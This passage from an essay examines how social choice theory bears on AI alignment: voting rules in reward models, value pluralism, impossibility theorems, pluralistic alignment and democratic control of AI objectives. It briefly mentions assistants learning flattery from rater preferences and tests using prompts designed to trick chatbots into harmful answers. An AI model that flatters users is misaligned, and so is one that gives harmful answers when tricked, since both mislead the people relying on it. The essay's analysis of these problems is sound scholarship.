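The result also depends on which candidate answers are listed. C comes directly below B in all five rankings, so it could be a clumsier wording of the same answer. Without C, A would win the points count, so adding a paraphrase can change what the chatbot learns to say. One correction is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but a designer still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as copies.

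None of these rules accounts for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit each from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 50 units each. Including the information is then worth an average of 9.2 units per user, but 80% of the feedback is against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Conversely, a method that gave full weight to strong feelings could let a small group with extreme preferences decide everything.

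Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons. The points count does give the right order if the differences between people are random noise of the same kind for every answer. In the Pell Grant example, however, they are differences in income, not random noise.

If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of opinions under mild conditions. The time people take to reply also gives information about how strongly they feel, and Frisch wanted to time his politicians with a stopwatch.

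The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can score every answer separately. Real reward models don't meet these assumptions. They score answers by shared features, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, a fitted model can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

### Values without a common scale

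The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a complete ranking. Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism, doubted that human values always produce one. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) summarises his view as a claim about values themselves, not about our ignorance of them. In his view, liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, and some conflicts between them can't be resolved without sacrificing something important. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for a designer to find, and any single score hides a conflict.

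The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose a fourth councillor, Ivo, thinks that neither the arts centre nor the clinic is better. Somebody then offers to add a piano to the arts centre. Ivo agrees that the piano improves the arts centre, but he still doesn't think the centre is better than the clinic.

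No single score can represent Ivo's view. If both buildings score 50, the piano takes the arts centre above 50 and therefore above the clinic. If their scores differ, one was already better. A sceptic may reply that the word "better" is vague, or that Ivo doesn't know which building is better, in which case scores with a margin of error would be enough. Chang's view allows more use of numbers than Berlin's, because Ivo could still say that an excellent clinic beats a shabby arts centre. A program could use scores for large differences but would need another method when the options are close.

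### Eckersley's case against objective functions

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley thought that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have no objective function in the strict sense. He relied on theorems from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts from four principles that most people find plausible. In this illustration with invented figures, a life at 100 is excellent and a life below 5 is barely worth living.

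| Comparison | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 are at least as good as 1,000 at 4 | Some number of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of very poor ones |
| 1,000 people at 4 are better than 1,000 at 3 | If everyone in each world is equal and the numbers match, higher welfare is better |
| 1,000 people at 3 are at least as good as 10 at 101 with 990 at 1 | Equality is worth a loss to a few if enough people gain |
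| 10 people at 101 with 990 at 1 are at least as good as 10 at 100 | Helping everyone already there and adding lives worth living doesn't make a world worse |

Together, the four comparisons imply that the first world is better than itself. An objective function gives each world one number, and no number is greater than itself, so every objective function must break at least one of the principles. Eckersley adds that learning the objective from people doesn't help, because their answers to a series of such comparisons would conflict in the same way.

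He recommends that a machine either leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or assign probabilities to which is better. Neither removes the conflict entirely. If the machine leaves comparisons unranked, it must leave at least two of the four unranked. If it uses probabilities, at least one principle has a 25% chance or more of being broken.

This argument is strongest for decisions that affect how many people will exist. Interest rates and kidney exchanges hardly affect that number, and DICE takes population size as given. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise between wellbeing, freedom, knowledge and fairness. In many ordinary decisions, the four principles do not conflict.

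### A machine still has to do something

A machine that leaves some options unranked must eventually choose one of them. Spizzirri argues that it then has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, and that asking is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. On this view, keeping several objectives separate only delays the need to weigh them.

One reply is that choosing between two options doesn't commit anyone to a rate of exchange between them. Ivo can vote for the clinic without believing it is better. But outsiders can treat repeated choices as evidence of weights, as economists did with the Fed. Free choice among unranked options can also go wrong. A machine with Ivo's views might swap the arts centre with a piano for the clinic, and later swap the clinic for the arts centre without one. Neither swap would be a loss by those views, but the machine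 would end up with something plainly worse than it had at the start. To avoid this, it could keep a record of what it has given up and refuse anything worse than that.

Arbitrary choice isn't always a failure either, as Diamond's coin toss suggested.

Governments have to choose among such options too. Eckersley points out that American regulators put a money value on a statistical life and that Britain's health service weights years of life by their quality. The impossibility theorems apply to these measures as much as to a machine, and he extends his warning to rigid bureaucracies. The conflict therefore remains when an official makes the decision instead of a program, but the official has to give reasons, and voters can replace the government she works for.

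Amartya Sen argued that many decisions don't need a complete ranking. We can take a range of reasonable weights and keep only the comparisons that hold for every weight in it. In the town of five, Ada wanted k, the extra weight on the worst-off resident, to be 1 and Eve wanted 3. For every k in that range, Plans X and Y each score at least 60 and Plan Z scores 42, so Ada and Eve can rule out Z while still disagreeing about X and Y. They would have to explain why they rejected Z, since it won every vote.

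In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply the same idea to AI. They call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the comparisons that society generally agrees on, such as that saving lives is good. Human rights similarly forbid some choices and leave many others open. To get more guidance, Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement instead of requiring unanimity.

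Relying on near-universal agreement can bring cycles back. Suppose near-universal means at least 90%, and ten people rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Nine of the ten then prefer each option to the next, all the way round the circle. Such a pattern would be rare in practice. The more common problem is that large groups agree on less, as Korinek and Balwit acknowledge, and people usually ask for a ruling on the questions that divide them.

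### Choosing the voting rule openly

Every reward model uses some voting rule, so developers could at least choose it deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, so none is neutral.

One alternative to the points count handles cycles with a lottery. It sets each option's probability so that no other option, or mixture of options, would beat the lottery by a majority on average. For Faye, Gus and Hana, this gives each building a one-in-three chance. For the five people choosing among A, B and C, it always picks A, because A beats both rivals by a majority. Developers can approach this result by training a chatbot to produce answers that people would prefer to those of its earlier versions, without giving each answer a fixed score.

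This method, called Nash learning from human feedback, has a theoretical advantage. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof about how far rules that use only anonymous comparisons can fall short of the highest possible average utility. If people's choices closely follow their utilities, the worst case for the standard method is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning, and no other rule has a substantially better worst case than Nash learning. But this doesn't show which method does better on ordinary questions, and adding a near-copy of an answer can still change the lottery.

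### Several answers instead of one

Pluralistic alignment aims to preserve disagreement rather than settle it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training on average preferences looks democratic but hides legitimate differences between people and groups. Developers can train a separate reward model for each group, present several answers side by side, or adapt a chatbot to its user. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to each user may reinforce what that person already believes.

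Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a more modest approach, a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. They used data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without labeling which standard each person had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. That fell to 13% when the researchers used one version of the new method and ranked answers by the low end of the range, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The range showed where the two standards conflicted, and the researchers chose to be cautious in those cases by using the low end.

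Developers often save money by having an AI system guess which answer a person would prefer, but the guesses are more accurate for some people than for others. Developers therefore have to decide whose preferences deserve the most effort. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) collect a limited number of human replies where the replies add most to a social welfare function. The function measures how accurately the training data represent each person, and it can give priority to a chosen group and to people whom the data represent badly. With human replies for 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75% to 86% of the average gap in predicting preferences between training only on AI guesses and training only on correct answers. Whoever applies the method chooses the priority group, so the mathematics again does not determine the weights.

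Some preferences are also too harmful to accommodate. *Position* (2026) calls for aligning AI with human aspirations and not human flaws. It proposes a non-negotiable minimum standard and accepts that this would exclude a vast range of preferences people have. Most people would probably support some minimum, but they would disagree about what belongs in it.

Pluralistic alignment works best when different people can have different results, as when a chatbot gives two users different advice. It works less well when a single decision has to cover everyone, such as a country's central bank interest rate or the choice of which patient receives a whole liver.

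### Norms that fit the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that a system with a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role, and that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. People's ratings are then evidence about the standard, so flattery doesn't become part of an assistant's job just because most raters prefer a flattering answer.

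We assess many human professionals this way. For example, we expect a judge to apply the law, whatever the average spectator would like. This approach also narrows the disagreement, since people who vote for different parties may have similar ideas about what a good assistant does. But roles give less guidance when the job is to divide something scarce. An official who allocates livers should be impartial and well informed, but these norms don't settle whether Maya's 30 extra years count for more than George's greater urgency. Someone also has to write the norms, and a company that sells an assistant may have its own idea of what a good one does.

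### Who sets the objective

Korinek and Balwit distinguish two meanings of alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one example, Mark runs a social network and builds a program to maximise users' engagement, but the program also increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed. If he knows and carries on, the program is doing what he wants and social alignment has failed. Better engineering can help in the first case, but the second requires law, social pressure or a different owner.

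A system can harm some people and still be socially aligned. Korinek and Balwit ask only that its benefits and harms strike the balance society would choose, so a program that displaces some jobs may still be worth having. They also consider an operator who cares about everyone equally. She would solve the problem as long as she knew what people wanted, but if she misjudged them, or they changed their minds, she would become a dictator.

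The Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that discussion of faulty objectives often hides a conflict of interest. In *The Means of Prediction*, Kasy (2025) gives the example of a hiring program that screens out applicants who are likely to have children or elderly relatives to look after. If this raises profits, the program has optimised correctly for the firm. He argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy needed to build AI sets its objectives, and that the people affected should control these resources democratically.

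Public systems such as Britain's liver scheme fit this account less well, because the error that disadvantaged cancer patients served nobody's interest. But Kasy's question is still useful there, since patients didn't choose the five-year limit either.

Engineers sometimes present optimisation as a way to keep politics out of a decision. Bertsimas and colleagues, for example, wrote that an algorithm frees leaders from political whims. This reasoning becomes circular if engineers justify the objective by calling the result optimal, because a timetable is optimal only under the objective somebody chose. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (Kloumann and Tygert, 2020) gives the extreme case of a function that equals 1 for whatever actually happens and 0 for everything else. Any outcome that occurs is then optimal, so calling it optimal adds no information.

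Kloumann and Tygert would rather imitate law and politics, which mostly set boundaries and react when something goes wrong, than try to design the best outcome in advance. They concede that this works badly if too many people push at the boundaries. It also works badly when the harm is irreversible, and setting the boundaries is as political as choosing weights.

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, states the argument for democratic control in four steps: AI systems maximise a measurable objective; people have different objectives, so some win and others lose; judging the result requires weighing one person's gains against another's losses; and therefore only democratic control can align a system's objective with social welfare. The last step is the most disputable. Voters may do better by handing a decision to someone they can't easily dismiss, which was the argument for independent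 central banks. Future generations can't vote on climate policy, and a majority can mistreat a minority. These are reasons to limit what a majority may decide, but they don't show that the owner of the computers should decide instead.

Kasy's idea of democratic control covers decisions in workplaces as well as national and global ones. He mentions assemblies chosen by lot and systems in which voters can delegate their votes, but offers no detailed plan. Any democratic body would still need a voting rule, and its members could have preferences like those of Faye, Gus and Hana. If it built the clinic, Faye would have grounds to ask who had set the order of the votes, and could try to change that order before the next decision.
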